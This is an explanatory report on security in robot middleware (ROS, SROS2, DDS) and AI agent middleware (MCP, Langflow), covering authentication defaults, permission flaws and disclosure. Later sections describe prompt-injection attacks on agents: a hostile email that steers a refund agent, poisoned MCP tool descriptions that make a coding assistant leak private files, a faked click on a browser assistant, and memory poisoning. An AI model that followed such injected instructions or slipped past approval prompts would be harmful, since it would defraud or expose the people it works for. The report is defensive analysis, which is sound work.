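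The Brown researchers got permission to test whether a stranger could control Herb2, a University of Washington robot whose exposed master had appeared in the scan. Its operators had opened it to the internet for an important demonstration. The researchers remotely watched through its camera, made it speak and moved its neck. They needed the lab's help to move the neck because ROS checks that both sides use the same message format, and the lab had not published the format for the neck. Many other robots use standard formats that anyone can download.

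The scans also found two of the Brown team's own robots. One was a Baxter, a research robot with a powerful arm. The researchers had opened a route through their router to work with it remotely and forgot to close the route when the project ended, so the robot stayed exposed for several months. A defence that relies on every operator remembering will often fail, since even people who study exposed robots can forget about one.

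Chen, Der and colleagues repeated the search from the University of California, Irvine, in autumn 2023 (*Understanding the Internet-Wide Vulnerability Landscape for ROS-based Robotic Vehicles*, 2024). They found an average of 194 exposed ROS 1 hosts per scan, nearly 60% more than Brown's average of 123.

| | Brown, 2017–18 | Irvine, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Exposed hosts in each scan | 144, 122, 102 | 202, 196, 185 |
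| Different hosts across all three scans | about 238 | 381 |
| Cleaning robots in each scan | none | 56, 65, 50 |
| Hosts at research institutions | over 70% | about 35% |

The Brown team estimated its total of 238 from how many hosts it saw more than once. In both studies, a single scan found only about half as many hosts as three scans combined. Many robots are online for just a few hours or days, although a robot that changed its name or address may also have been counted twice.

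Cleaning robots, mostly household vacuums, account for most of the increase. Without them, the Irvine average would be 137, about 12% above Brown's. It is also harder to blame the operators of these robots. A laboratory chooses ROS and can read its warnings, but a household that buys a vacuum probably doesn't know it runs ROS. The manufacturer is much better placed to close the connection.

Neither study can estimate the share of ROS robots exposed, because robots behind firewalls don't respond to scans. DeMarinis and colleagues cite a survey of industrial-robot experts in which 30% had robots accessible from the internet and 76% had never had a professional security assessment. Those figures suggest the problem extends beyond a few dozen robots, but they cover all industrial robots, not just those running ROS.

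Attackers do not seem to have taken much interest in ROS. Brown University's *ROS Internet Mapping Project* reported no known attacks on ROS at the time. The Brown team also set up a decoy machine, and the only connection to it came from their own scan. Chen and colleagues later placed decoys on cloud servers around the world and attracted visitors looking specifically for ROS, but judged none of them malicious. However, these decoys ran a tutorial program in which one node sends another a short text every second, so an intruder who wanted a working robot would have had little reason to stay.

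### Certificates in ROS 2

ROS 2 operators can authenticate nodes with the certificates that SROS2 sets up. The robot's owner holds the certificate authority, which consists of a secret key for signing certificates and a public key for checking the signatures. When two nodes connect, each checks that the owner's authority signed the other's certificate and sends a challenge that only the certificate's true holder can answer. The nodes then agree on new keys for their messages.

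The owner issues the robots' certificates without an outside company, so the owner can add a robot without asking anyone. But the owner has to guard the signing key, because anyone who copied it could issue certificates that the whole fleet would accept.

Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues divide securing a robot into six steps, from mapping its programs to monitoring it in use. The operator has to return to the first step when the robot or its network changes. The SROS2 tools automate much of this work. They can observe a running robot, draft a list of the permissions it needs and produce the certificates. In 2022, however, they offered no specific help with transferring those files securely to the robots.

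Suppose a warehouse has 100 robots with five enclaves each. Someone has to install 500 sets of credentials on the right machines. Using one enclave per robot would cut this to 100 sets. A single enclave for the whole swarm would need only one set, copied to every robot, but an intruder who stole the key from one robot could then pose as any of them.

Authentication makes the fleet harder to hijack, but expired certificates can stop many robots at once. If the warehouse issued all of its certificates on the same day and forgot to renew them, robots that restarted after the expiry date would reject one another's connections.

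It is hard to tell how many operators take on this work. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues cite a survey of the ROS community in which 73% of participants thought they had invested too little in protecting their robots, and only 26% said they had actually invested. They blame the gap partly on inexperience and partly on tools that are too hard to use. But the survey covered security in general, and a company could have bought a firewall and left SROS2 off. The internet scan for exposed DDS services doesn't show what share of ROS 2 robots require authentication either, because a DDS program can answer discovery messages even with its security features on.

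Some operators don't get to choose, because a manufacturer such as Unitree has left the DDS channel open. A password on the robot's Wi-Fi is only a partial substitute, because authentication in one layer of a robot's communications does not automatically extend to the next, as Sabouri points out.

### How MCP's login rules developed

Early users of MCP ran the client and server on the same local machine, according to Descope (2025), a company that sells login software. Authentication matters less there than on a server that anyone on the internet can contact. For remote servers, MCP uses OAuth, which lets a user approve an agent's access without giving it a password.

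Suppose an agent needs invoices from an accounting service. The client sends the user to an authorization server, where the user logs in and approves the request. The authorization server returns a short-lived code, which the client exchanges for a token to include in its calls to the accounting service. WorkOS, another seller of login software, explains that each token should work at only one MCP server. Since June 2025, clients have had to name that server when they request a token, and the server must check that the token was meant for it. Otherwise, a dishonest server could use a token it received to access another server. WorkOS says both requirements are still often unmet.

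According to the Model Context Protocol changelog, the November 2025 version let clients request further permissions as they needed them. Auth0's *Model Context Protocol Nov 2025 Specification Update* (2026) describes two other additions. An organisation could approve connections on behalf of its employees, and clients had to get the user's explicit consent before installing or running a local server.

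The same version introduced client metadata documents, which change how an authorization server identifies a program that requests access. In many OAuth systems, a developer registers each program by hand in advance. That is impractical for MCP, where a client may connect to a server its developer has never heard of.

MCP's earlier method was dynamic client registration, in which the client registers itself with each new authorization server and receives an identifier. The server accumulates records created by strangers and has little way of telling whether a program registered as Claude really is Claude. With a metadata document, the developer publishes a description of the client at a web address where the authorization server can read it, and that address becomes the client's identifier. Taking over the developer's website is harder for an impostor than copying a name, but the address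 doesn't guarantee that the program is safe.

The July 2026 Model Context Protocol specification recommends metadata documents and leaves dynamic registration optional. WorkOS describes dynamic registration as deprecated, meaning it still works but developers should move away from it. According to the Agentic AI Foundation, a client that registers dynamically must now state whether it is a web application or one installed on a device, so the authorization server can apply the right checks.

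That version's issuer check stops a client that is logging in to two services at once from sending the accounting service's login code to the other company. The Model Context Protocol proposal requires the client to abandon the login if the issuer's name doesn't match the one it expected. The proposal reuses an existing OAuth rule, so developers can use familiar tools.

The check is incomplete because authorization servers don't have to send their name. According to the draft Model Context Protocol text, a later version is expected to require this. The rule that ties a client's credentials to their issuer guards against a similar mix-up.

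These rules make login safer on servers that require it. But authorization in MCP remains optional, as WorkOS notes, so a developer can follow the specification and still publish a server that accepts calls from anyone.

### How many MCP servers require a login

Censys, a company that scans the internet, found 12,520 MCP services exposed to the public in late April 2026. Kale (2026) reports the figure in *MCP's new spec turns a planted prompt into a stolen credential* and adds that the protocol requires no authentication by default. But the scan counted reachable services, some of which may reject callers without a token.

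The total also depends on what the scanner counts, which may explain why OX Security's figure from the same month was lower.

Trent (2026) writes in *MCP as the New Attack Surface* that researchers have repeatedly found public MCP servers that let anyone list and use their tools, including tools that run commands or search databases. He gives no count, so his account shows that the problem exists but not how common it is.

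A useful survey would take a random sample of servers and record which ones reveal their tools without a login. It would also need to separate harmless cases, such as a server that searches published documentation, from dangerous ones, such as a server that can read a company's invoices. A survey of public servers would still miss those inside company networks, which an intruder or a misled agent might be able to reach.

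### Langflow's automatic login

Langflow, an open-source tool for building AI agents, can require a password. But through version 1.12.8, its default setting logged in every visitor as a superuser, an account with full rights. A description in the code warned that the setting "bypasses authentication and should only be used in development environments", according to The Hacker News' *Critical Langflow Flaws Could Let Unauthenticated Attackers Run Code on Servers* (2026). An operator who never looked at that setting would not have seen the warning.

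IBM, which handles vulnerability reports for Langflow, disclosed in a *Security Bulletin* (2026) on 2 July that anyone who could reach a default installation could obtain administrator access that lasted 365 days. It rated the flaw 9.8 out of 10. In another bulletin that day, IBM (2026) reported that strangers could run their own code on default installations. Less than two weeks later, IBM (2026) disclosed that Langflow contained hard-coded credentials, a weakness that an operator usually can't fix by choosing a better password.

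| Date of IBM's bulletin | Affected versions | What an outsider could gain | Version with the repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 July 2026 | 1.0.0 to 1.10.0 | Full administrator access through automatic login | 1.10.1 |
| 2 July 2026 | 1.0.0 to 1.10.0 | The ability to run code on default installations | 1.10.1 |
| 14 July 2026 | 1.0.0 to 1.10.1 | Access through hard-coded credentials | 1.10.2 |
| 28 October 2026 | 1.0.0 to 1.12.8 | A way round authentication, and the ability to run code | 1.13.0 |

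The October bulletin showed that the July repair had not fixed the problem. IBM attributed one of the flaws to "an incomplete remediation of an auto-login security control", as quoted by The Hacker News. Trent explains that earlier repairs had made anonymous sessions expire sooner, but Langflow still gave them full rights. An operator who had installed version 1.10.1 promptly could reasonably have believed that the problem was fixed.

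Version 1.13.0, released on 22 October, turned automatic login off by default. IBM offered no workaround for operators who could not upgrade. Upgrading doesn't undo an earlier intrusion, so KIberblick's *Langflow* (2026) advised anyone whose server had been open to the internet to replace the keys stored on it.

By 30 October, CISA's list of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to have used included neither of the two critical Langflow flaws in the October bulletin. It did include six other Langflow flaws, among them the July flaw that let strangers run code, which CISA added in August. Trent notes that criminals had used an older Langflow flaw, also a missing login check, in ransomware campaigns. Weak authentication in agent software has therefore led to real attacks, whereas the ROS scans and decoys found no real attacks.

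Operators bear some responsibility for putting a tool with full rights on the open internet. But Langflow's developers set the default, so it was also a shared weakness. According to The Hacker News, the October bulletin does not specify whether servers with automatic login turned off were also vulnerable, so it is unclear whether an operator who had followed the warning in the code was safe.

### The case for stricter defaults

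ROS 1, ROS 2, MCP and Langflow have all left much of authentication to operators. Rosbridge, an add-on that connects web programs to ROS robots, also did this. DeMarinis and colleagues note that it offered encryption, caller authentication and limits on which topics a program could use, but that all three were optional and off by default. Their scan found 15 Rosbridge systems open to the internet. By contrast, every PR2, an early research robot that ran ROS, came with a VPN that its manufacturer had already configured.

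These cases suggest that a security feature does little good if people have to find it and switch it on, but they do not prove it, because none compares similar users who started with different defaults.

There is also a serious argument for permissive defaults. Newcomers want to see a tool work before they learn to secure it. If the first hour goes badly, they may choose another tool or disable the protection. The Brown researchers exposed their Baxter robot because the router that shielded it also stopped them from working remotely. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues argue that robot security will suffer badly unless the tools are easy to use.

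Changing a default later can also cause problems for existing users. Langflow users who relied on automatic login had to prepare their accounts for a password before upgrading to 1.13.0, or risk being unable to sign in. The Hacker News, citing Langflow's documentation, warns that users who respond by deleting and reinstalling the program can permanently lose their work.

A small calculation shows what the disagreement depends on. Let *a* be the share of users who would turn on an optional login, *b* the share who would turn off a default one, and *L* the share whom a strict default would drive to an unprotected alternative. The unprotected shares are:

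login off by default: 1 − a

login on by default: L + (1 − L)b

Suppose, using invented figures, that only 10% of users would turn on an optional login, while a login that was on by default would drive away 25% of users and be turned off by 20% of the rest. The optional login would leave 90% of users unprotected. The default login would leave 40% unprotected, counting everyone who left as unprotected. It would still protect more users than the optional login unless it drove away more than 87.5% of them. But if 60% would have turned on the optional login, either approach would leave 40% unprotected, and if the default login drove away any more users, it would protect fewer people than the optional one.

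Without figures on how many operators enable SROS2 or MCP's optional authentication, nobody can say how much a stricter default would help. The calculation also treats all unprotected users alike, although an intruder could do far more harm with a hospital's agent than with a student's test project.

Developers can avoid part of the trade-off by requiring a password only when a tool accepts connections from other machines. Trent advises operators to let MCP servers accept connections only from their own machine unless they have a deliberate reason to open them. If tools started with that setting and no password, beginners would notice little difference.

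A rule that trusts every local connection might still let through requests from other websites, because a browser runs on the user's own machine. IBM warned in its July bulletin that Langflow's permissive settings for such requests could let a site steal an administrator token through a visitor's browser.

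## Can middleware limit what a compromised or misled agent does?

Authentication doesn't help when an attacker has taken over a robot that holds a valid certificate, or when an agent that logged in properly has read something that misleads it. The damage then depends on permissions, which determine what an authenticated party may do. Suppose a company's support agent may read customers' mail and issue refunds. If an attacker takes control of it, the company would want it to be unable to do anything else, and to lose the right to issue refunds as soon as somebody notices.

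SROS2 offers robots this kind of protection through signed permissions files. In 2022, Deng and colleagues examined how well it works when an attacker takes over one robot in a group. They assumed that the owner had switched on encryption, issued the certificates safely and written correct permissions. The attacker could read and change any file on the captured robot but could not forge a certificate or break the encryption. The study is therefore mostly a test of the middleware, because mistakes by the owner can't explain its main findings.

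### How the researchers checked SROS2

ROS 2 has more than 500,000 lines of code in several programming languages, too many to check by hand, so Deng and colleagues used software to map the parts that handle communication. The resulting graph had 1,283 elements, many of which only checked a developer's input and reported errors. The researchers removed these, read the 89 functions that remained, and identified 23 that were critical to communication between nodes.

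From these 23 functions they wrote a formal model, a precise description of what the owner, each node and each node's DDS connection can do, and in what order. They then gave the model to a model checker, a program that explores the states a system can reach and looks for any that break a stated rule. They took six rules from ROS 2's official threat model:

1. Every node may use at least one topic.
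2. Every topic has at least one node that may publish on it and one that may subscribe.
3. The publishing rights that DDS enforces always match those the owner has set.
4. The same is true of subscription rights.
5. A node publishes or receives messages only if the enforced rights allow it.
6. A subscriber can read a topic's messages but learns nothing else about who publishes them.

The third rule can be written as an equation. Let *owner(i, j)* be 1 if the owner allows node *i* to publish on topic *j*, and 0 if not. Let *enforced(i, j)* be 1 if DDS actually lets it. Then the rule is:

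always, for every i and j: enforced(i, j) = owner(i, j)

The "always" in this requirement is hard to satisfy because the owner may change a robot's rights while it is working, and the enforced rights have to change with them.

When a rule fails, the model checker produces the sequence of events that broke it, and the researchers could trace each event back to the code. They modelled a small official sample project with two nodes and two topics. Their method can find flaws but can't rule out others. They found one more weakness by hand. DDS sends a separate copy of a message to each recipient at nearly the same time, so an eavesdropper can work out who is receiving it even though the content is encrypted.

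### Four flaws in the permissions

The researchers found four flaws through model checking and their own reading. All four were present in the three most used releases of the time. The researchers tested the first three flaws in simulations of real multi-robot projects.

| Flaw | Cause | Result in simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Old permissions stayed valid | SROS2 replaced a permissions file without cancelling the old one | At an airport, a cleaning robot collected access to the doors in every zone it had worked in, and shut them on other robots |
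| New permissions needed a restart | DDS read the permissions only when a program started | On a campus, a robot went on reporting another robot's position after losing the right to, and the other robot crashed |
| A default setting leaked who talks to whom | SROS2 signed the messages' outer layer but did not encrypt it | In a clinic, a robot followed the others' locations and inferred their tasks |
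| Official examples revealed too much | Permissions files were readable and described other nodes' rights | Not simulated |

In both of the first two flaws, the owner takes away a robot's right, but the change takes effect only if that robot uses the new file or restarts its programs. An attacker who has compromised the robot can keep the old file or leave the programs running. A safer design would have the other robots enforce the change.

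The leak in the default setting was already publicly known. Tenable's *CVE-2019-19625* traces it to a configuration file that came with SROS2. Tenable's *CVE-2019-19627* adds that SROS2 leaked information about nodes regardless of the value of the main setting involved, so a better default would not have fully fixed the problem. Developers in the ROS community had written patches, but Deng and colleagues found that the project had not merged them into the main version three years later.

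In the official ROS 2 projects that Deng and colleagues examined, most of the permissions files contained more than the nodes needed. A developer who used one as a template would give every robot a readable description of other robots' access. The researchers left this flaw out of their tests because the owner can fix it by writing narrower files.

They repeated the other attacks with three real TurtleBot3 robots and a warehouse program from Amazon. False position reports made a robot drive into walls and other robots when its own obstacle avoidance was off. When it was on, the robot stopped working because its instructions conflicted with its sensor readings. Obstacle avoidance limited the harm to an outage, although it is a local safeguard unrelated to permissions.

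An operator would have had trouble finding the culprit in any of these cases, because ROS 2 messages did not identify their publisher and SROS2 kept no logs.

### What Open Robotics changed, and what remains open

Open Robotics acknowledged the flaws. According to *secure sros2*, the study's project page, the ROS 2 team got in touch in December 2021, and by July 2022 the development version included a way to revoke certificates. Ubuntu's *ROS 2 Humble security, a tour of the new and improved features* dates the feature to Humble, the long-term release of 2022. An operator can now add a revocation list to an enclave, and its nodes will reject any listed certificate, even if it has not expired.

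This is an improvement, but under the SROS2 guide's procedure the operator still has to create the list by hand and link it into each enclave that should reject the certificate. In the earlier example of a warehouse with 500 enclaves, one stolen robot would mean updating nearly all of them. Deng and colleagues wrote that a complete, automated solution was still missing.

A revocation list also cancels an entire identity, so it can't remove a single permission. A cleaning robot that moves to another zone, for example, should lose access to one set of doors but keep its other rights. Deng and colleagues suggest updating the robot's certificates whenever its permissions change. That might suit a fleet whose robots keep the same job for months, but a robot that changes zones ten times a day would need new certificates each time.

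In the current release, ROS 2's *Setting access controls* tells the operator to change the permissions file and sign it again before launching the node. It doesn't offer a way to narrow the rights of a node that is already running. RTI, the maker of Connext, warns that revoking a certificate is not enough, because the operator must also close the channels that the compromised program has already opened. RTI has published an example of removing such a program from a live system, and its manual, *Security Plugins*, covers revocation and online certificate checks. Live removal is therefore possible with DDS, but it may require a particular product and extra work.

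This is partly due to the DDS standard. In a ROS forum thread, *Matching the dynamic nature of ROS to the static nature of DDS*, developers quoted the standard's statement that permissions "can be revoked/changed" but could not tell whether the underlying mechanism covered every kind of change or only revocation. The Object Management Group (OMG), which publishes the standard, has a proposal on file in *DDS-SECURITY 1.3b1 RTF* to add settings for revocation lists and online checks. The newest formal version listed in OMG's *DDS Security* (2026) is 1.2.

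Deng and colleagues proposed a different remedy, in which the sender encrypts each message so that only the intended recipients can read it. Recipients also discard messages from senders that are not on a list supplied by the owner. A robot that keeps using an old permission then can't read the others' messages, and they ignore the ones it sends. This moves enforcement to the honest robots. The scheme added about 4 milliseconds to each message and raised processor use from 42.5% to 62.9% in a navigation task. The owner would still have to get each new list to the honest robots, and the scheme can't stop an insider from flooding the network.

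### Robots shared by several tenants

Deng and colleagues assumed that one owner controlled the whole system. But a robot may run software from several parties, called tenants, that have no particular reason to trust one another. *Investigating Security Threats in Multi-Tenant ROS 2 Systems* (Xia, Gao and Shi, 2025) found that 45 of 54 open-source ROS 2 projects used packages from outside developers. It examined what one malicious package or robot could do to the rest.

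Researchers found SROS2's permissions too coarse to contain a compromised node. A node with permission to publish on a topic can publish anything there, and subscribers can't tell which node sent a message. In Autoware, an open-source system for self-driving vehicles, several packages share one topic for the positions of the vehicle and its parts. In a simulation, a package allowed to use this topic published false positions under another package's label, and the vehicle's estimate of its location drifted away from its true location.

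Protected information could also leak through a program that was allowed to read it. Autoware collects details of system errors on one topic, and some of those details reappear on a second topic for displaying error messages. A package that SROS2 barred from the first topic could read them on the second. SROS2 enforced each permission as written, but it controls access to topics and doesn't track information as it moves between them.

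Xia and colleagues also found that SROS2 credentials were only loosely tied to a node. Any node with a suitable name could use a leaked enclave, and a node could start another that did not inherit its restrictions. In a simulated office, a cleaning robot that should have stayed in the public area controlled the door to a private room. The researchers write that an owner can cancel an enclave only by waiting for it to expire or by replacing the files on every device and restarting the nodes. They overlook revocation lists, which the Humble release they tested already supported, but their complaint about the work involved still applies.

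The paper's clearest example is ROS1-bridge, an official program that connects ROS 2 to the ROS 1 parts that many projects still have. It copies messages between topics that have the same name on both sides. SROS2 can keep a malicious node away from a camera topic in ROS 2, but ROS 1 has no such control. In the paper's test, the node joined the ROS 1 side and received the camera's pictures through the bridge. It could also send a command through the bridge to the protected camera. The node didn't have to break SROS2, because the bridge had legitimate access to both sides.

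The ROS 2 team acknowledged the findings and discussed them at a management meeting, but Xia and colleagues report no fix. The researchers suggest tying each enclave to one node and letting recipients verify who sent each message. They also wrote a program that reads a package's code before installation and lists the topics the package will use, so an owner can spot unwanted overlaps. The program found 92.6% of 539 topics.

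### Which lessons apply to agents

The need for quick revocation applies directly. Suppose the company notices that its support agent is issuing strange refunds and withdraws its right to do so. If the refund server accepts the agent's existing token until it expires, the agent can carry on in the meantime, much like the robot with an old permissions file. The possible loss is:

refunds per minute × value of each refund × minutes until the right ends

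If an agent's permission is withdrawn with an hour left on its token, and it keeps issuing two $50 refunds a minute, the loss would be 2 × $50 × 60 = $6,000. With a fresh permission check on each request, the loss after the withdrawal would be close to zero.

Agent middleware is in a better position here than DDS because each MCP request is now self-contained, so a server or gateway can decide each time whether to allow it. But a developer may still choose to trust any token that has not expired.

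A central check can also block legitimate work when it fails. When a member of the ROS community asked about adding a central service to approve communication in ROS 2, a reply in *Implementation of online arbiter in SROS/SROS2* objected that this would introduce a single point of failure. If nodes needed the service's approval to connect, anyone who took it down could prevent communication. Agents that depend on a gateway have the same weakness. The support company could limit the disruption by deciding in advance what happens if the gateway's policy service is unreachable. For instance, the agent could keep reading mail but hold all refunds.

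Sample code needs as much care with agents as with robots, because developers may copy permissions they don't need. A tutorial for a mail tool may ask for the right to read, send and delete messages so that the example works the first time. If the developer of a support agent that only has to read messages copies the tutorial, an attacker who takes over the agent can also send mail in the company's name and delete the evidence. The SROS2 guide carries a similar risk. Its basic demonstration uses authentication and encryption without access control, so any authenticated node may use any topic. The guide explains this and then shows how to add limits, but a developer who stops once the demonstration works will not have added them.

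Developers who copy an example policy don't automatically get later improvements to it. ROS 2's *Changelog for package sros2* records one such improvement in May 2024, when the maintainers updated the sample policies to cover new topics. Excessive rights can also come from a company's own choices, as with LiteLLM's agent platform, which held a credential for the company's whole GitHub organisation.

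The lesson about bridges may be the most useful of the three, because companies rarely replace all their software at once. The support company, for example, might put its refund server behind a strict login but keep an old connector that issues a refund whenever someone marks a support ticket "approved". An agent with no refund rights could then cause refunds by editing tickets. Checking the agent's own permissions would not reveal this, so the company would have to trace every route that ends in a refund and find out who can start it.

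A leak like the one in Autoware can also happen with agents. An agent that may read private mail and write to a shared project page can copy something from the mail to the page without exceeding its permissions, and everyone who can see the page can then read it.

### Valid permissions and the confused deputy

All of these measures work only if the harmful request comes from someone who shouldn't be able to make it. Suppose a customer's email contains a line telling the agent to refund an order to a different card, and the agent obeys. The middleware would allow the refund because the agent has logged in, its token hasn't expired, and it has permission to read mail and issue refunds.

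Computer scientists call this the confused deputy problem, after Norm Hardy's paper *The Confused Deputy* (1988). Hardy described a compiler, a program that translates code, on a shared computer. The compiler had permission to write to the folder where it kept usage statistics, which also held the computer's billing records. A user asked the compiler to save some output and gave the name of the billing file. The user didn't have permission to write to that file, but the compiler did, so it overwrote the records. Hardy's compiler was a confused deputy because it used its own authority on behalf of a user who lacked it.

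Robots can also have this problem. In the campus simulation by Deng and colleagues, the control station was authorised to direct the robot that crashed, but relied on false positions to do so. Sabouri finds that protections for the communications of four-legged robots are already used in the field, while defences against false sensor data are largely experimental. The comparison between robots and agents therefore partly holds here, but a false position or forged velocity can't give its recipient a new purpose, whereas text can steer an agent towards any tool it has, including ones unrelated to the task.

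Hardy's remedy was to make a request carry the authority of the person behind it. A refund server could require that the order belong to the customer whose email prompted the refund and that the money go back to the original card. A dishonest customer could then get at most an undeserved refund on their own purchase. This works because the server can check both conditions without understanding the email.

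For more varied tasks, the software must keep track of which instructions came from the user and which came from a document. That is difficult because the model receives both as one stream of text. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) proposes dividing the work between two models and ordinary code. One model writes a plan from the user's request alone, and the other reads the untrusted documents but cannot call any tools. The code carries out the plan, records where each piece of data came from, and blocks any tool call that breaks the security policy. On AgentDojo, a set of test tasks for agents, the system completed 77% of tasks with this protection, compared with 84% for an unprotected system.

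A loss of seven percentage points seems modest for a guarantee that doesn't depend on the model resisting persuasion. However, the guarantee is only as good as the policies someone writes, and it doesn't cover false statements, so a document could still make the agent give its user a wrong summary. The approach also works better for tasks that can be planned in advance than for open-ended ones, in which the agent has to read a document before deciding what to do next.

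### Attacks that approval prompts did not stop

Many agents ask a person for approval before they take a risky step. Two demonstrations show how this safeguard can fail even when the person is paying attention.

In April 2025, the security company Invariant Labs published *MCP Security Notification*, about the descriptions that MCP servers supply for their tools. A model reads the whole description, but users often see only a short version. Invariant Labs built a tool that looked harmless and put instructions to the model in its description. A coding assistant that connected to it read private files and included their contents in a call to the tool. The assistant asked for approval, but its prompt did not show the full input, so the user could not easily see what they were approving. The company also pointed out that a server could change a description after a user had accepted it, and that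 one server's description could influence how an agent used another server's tools.

Pinning can help with the changed descriptions, because a client can store the version the user approved and warn the user if it later differs. It would not catch a description that was malicious from the start. Showing the full description and input would help with the rest, though many users would not read them.

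The other demonstration concerns Claude for Chrome, Anthropic's browser assistant. *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) describes it as one of four attacks on AI agents, including memory poisoning, that separate research teams published within about ten days in July 2026. Manifold Security found that any other extension in the same browser could make the assistant read the user's Gmail, Google Docs and calendar. The assistant started certain built-in tasks in response to a click without checking that a person had made it, so another extension could fake the click.

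Manifold rated this as high severity under the default settings, and as critical if the user had turned on "Act without asking" mode, in which the assistant read the data silently. The approval prompts still had some value, since turning them off made the attack worse. But the case also shows that requiring a person's consent only helps if the software can tell real consent from an imitation.

Constantin presents the four attacks as one pattern, in which a model's mistakes become exploitable once it has access to a person's accounts. This describes the danger fairly, but it groups together causes that need different fixes. The fake click exploited a missing check in ordinary code, which the developer can add without changing the model. In the tool description attack, the model read hostile text and followed it. With poisoned memory, an agent can store harmful text during one task and act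 on it during another. By then, a prompt asking the user to approve the action may not show where the idea came from.

### What gateways can enforce

The request headers that MCP introduced in July 2026 made it easier to control agents from outside, because a gateway can use them to allow or refuse calls to particular tools. The Agentic AI Foundation said such rules had been so awkward that in most cases it had seen, nobody wrote them. An operator can now block a tool in one region, or limit how often each customer's agents may use it, with the kind of rule that web gateways have applied for years.

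The support company could set the gateway to let its agent call only the tools for reading mail and issuing refunds. If a malicious email led the agent to try to delete a customer's account, the gateway would block the call. The same rule would apply to every agent behind the gateway, including those built with an insecure framework. This is the strongest argument that shared middleware can make fleets safer.

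But a tool's name is little help in judging whether a particular call is proper. An honest refund and a fraudulent one, for example, have the same header. Xia and colleagues found the same coarseness in ROS 2 topics. To tell the two refunds apart, the gateway or the refund server must check the amount, the order and the customer.

Tigera's *The New MCP Headers Are a Gift to Gateways* points out that the headers also do not close the gaps in identity, permission and records that Tigera found in the specification as a whole. An operator has to combine the headers with a verified token, a policy and a log.

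An attacker who controls the client could name one tool in the header and another in the body of the request, so if the gateway reads only the header, something else must check that the two match. The headers also apply only to requests over the web. A server that runs on the same machine as the agent, as is common for coding assistants, normally receives its messages directly, so they don't pass through a network gateway.

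Managed authorization works at an earlier stage. MCP's official extension for it, Enterprise Managed Authorization, now lets a company decide centrally which servers its employees' agents may connect to. This should prevent many mistakes that individual employees would make, for the same reason that Birman and Schneider favoured a single expert-made configuration. The company can also cut off a suspicious server in one place. The extension doesn't protect against a hostile email that arrives through an approved mail server, and a mistake in the central policy would affect every agent in the company at once.

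### Sandboxes and human approval

A sandbox restricts which files a program can open and which network addresses it can contact. Like a robot's obstacle avoidance, it works regardless of what caused the dangerous action. A coding agent in a sandbox can't upload a private key to a stranger's server if the sandbox blocks both the key file and the server.

*Beyond permission prompts* (Anthropic, 2025) reports that sandboxing reduced permission prompts in the company's coding agent, Claude Code, by 84% in internal use. The figure doesn't measure how many attacks were prevented, but fewer prompts can still help security because people can give each one more thought. A sandbox would help the support agent less, because the agent needs to reach both the mail server and the refund server to do its job, and the fraud involves only those two.

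Human approval is better suited to refunds. Under the July 2026 version of the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a server can respond to a call with a request for more input. The client asks the user, then repeats the call with the answer. Inian Parameshwaran of Supabase, a database company, said in the MCP announcement that the company's tools would use this to have users confirm the cost of a new project or a query that would delete data. This is safer than relying on the model to ask, because the server controls when the question is asked. A misled model can't skip it, provided that the client shows it to a person.

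Anthropic reported in *Claude Code auto mode* (2026) that users approved 93% of the agent's permission prompts. Most of the requests were probably harmless, so the figure doesn't show that users were careless. But a person who has approved dozens of harmless requests may not look closely at the next one.

*Piloting Claude for Chrome* (2025) reports Anthropic's tests of a browser agent that could act without approval. In 123 tests based on 29 kinds of attack, the attacks succeeded 23.6% of the time without added protections and 11.2% of the time with them. These figures are from August 2025, and newer models may do better. Even a much lower rate would be a problem for a company that receives thousands of emails a day, because an attacker can send as many attempts as they like.

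Human approval can be more effective when operators require it for fewer actions. If the support agent proposes 500 refunds a day and a clerk spends ten seconds on each, the reviews take about 83 minutes, but ten seconds is hardly enough to look up an order. If only the 25 refunds above $100 need approval, the clerk can spend more than three minutes on each in the same total time. An attacker could then keep every fraudulent refund below $100, so the refund server also needs a daily limit on unreviewed refunds, say $2,000 in total. This would cap the loss even if the model and the gateway both missed the fraud.

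## Do warnings and fixes reach the people who run the software?

Permissions, sandboxes and human approval limit what an attacker can do with a flaw, but the flaw remains until someone fixes it. Whoever finds the flaw reports it to the maintainer, who writes a fix and releases a new version. Projects that build on the software then adopt that version, and operators install it. One fix can protect everyone who shares a piece of middleware only if all of these people act before attackers do.

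### One notice for six vendors

The DDS vulnerabilities of 2021 were initially publicized better than most. On 11 November, CISA published a single notice covering all six vendors, and four days later the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security (2021) passed it on to operators in Canada. Robot owners who weren't sure which DDS product their robot contained could check all six vendors in one place.

| Product | Affected versions | Repair offered |
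|---|---|---|
| Cyclone DDS | Before 0.8.0 | Latest patches |
| Fast DDS | Before 2.4.0 | Latest patches |
| OpenDDS | Before 3.18.1 | Version 3.18.1 |
| CoreDX | Before 5.9.1 | Version 5.9.1, behind a login |
| Connext Professional and Secure | 4.2 to 6.1.0 | Patches from the customer portal or support staff |
| Connext Micro | 3.0.0 and later | Patches from the customer portal or support staff |
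| Gurum DDS | All | None |

Gurum Networks did not respond when CISA tried to coordinate with it, so CISA could only tell the product's users to contact the company themselves.

The other five vendors offered repairs, but not all were easy to get. RTI and Twin Oaks, the maker of CoreDX, required a customer account to access theirs. A robot's manufacturer probably has such an account, but a hospital that bought the robot may not. The notice was also inconsistent about Connext Micro. Its list of affected products started at version 3.0.0, while its description of the flaw started at version 2.4, so an operator with version 2.4 who read only the list would have thought the robot was safe. The vendors' fixes for the weakness in the DDS standard were only partial, so updating to a new version did not fully remove it.

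After that, the repair still had to reach the robots. Most ROS 2 users get Fast DDS as part of the standard installation, so they depend on the ROS 2 maintainers to include the repaired version. If a manufacturer has built ROS 2 into a finished product, its customers also have to wait for new firmware. CISA sensibly advised operators to keep these systems off the internet and behind firewalls, but a robot with no internet connection can't download an update, so someone has to copy it over manually.

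### How ROS 2 takes in reports

ROS 2 has had a formal route for the first of these steps since before the DDS notice. Open Robotics' *ROS 2 Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* (REP-2006) asks anyone who finds a flaw to email a private address read by a small group of security officers. The officers normally reply within two business days, then send an assessment of the risk and, where possible, a date for the fix. Both sides keep the flaw secret until the fix is out or 90 days have passed, unless they agree otherwise. If a flaw affects many organisations, Open Robotics can bring in a neutral coordinator such as CISA's industrial team, as the DDS researchers did.

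The policy also says Open Robotics won't take legal action against people who look for flaws in good faith, but they may not test a working robot without its owner's consent, because somebody could get hurt.

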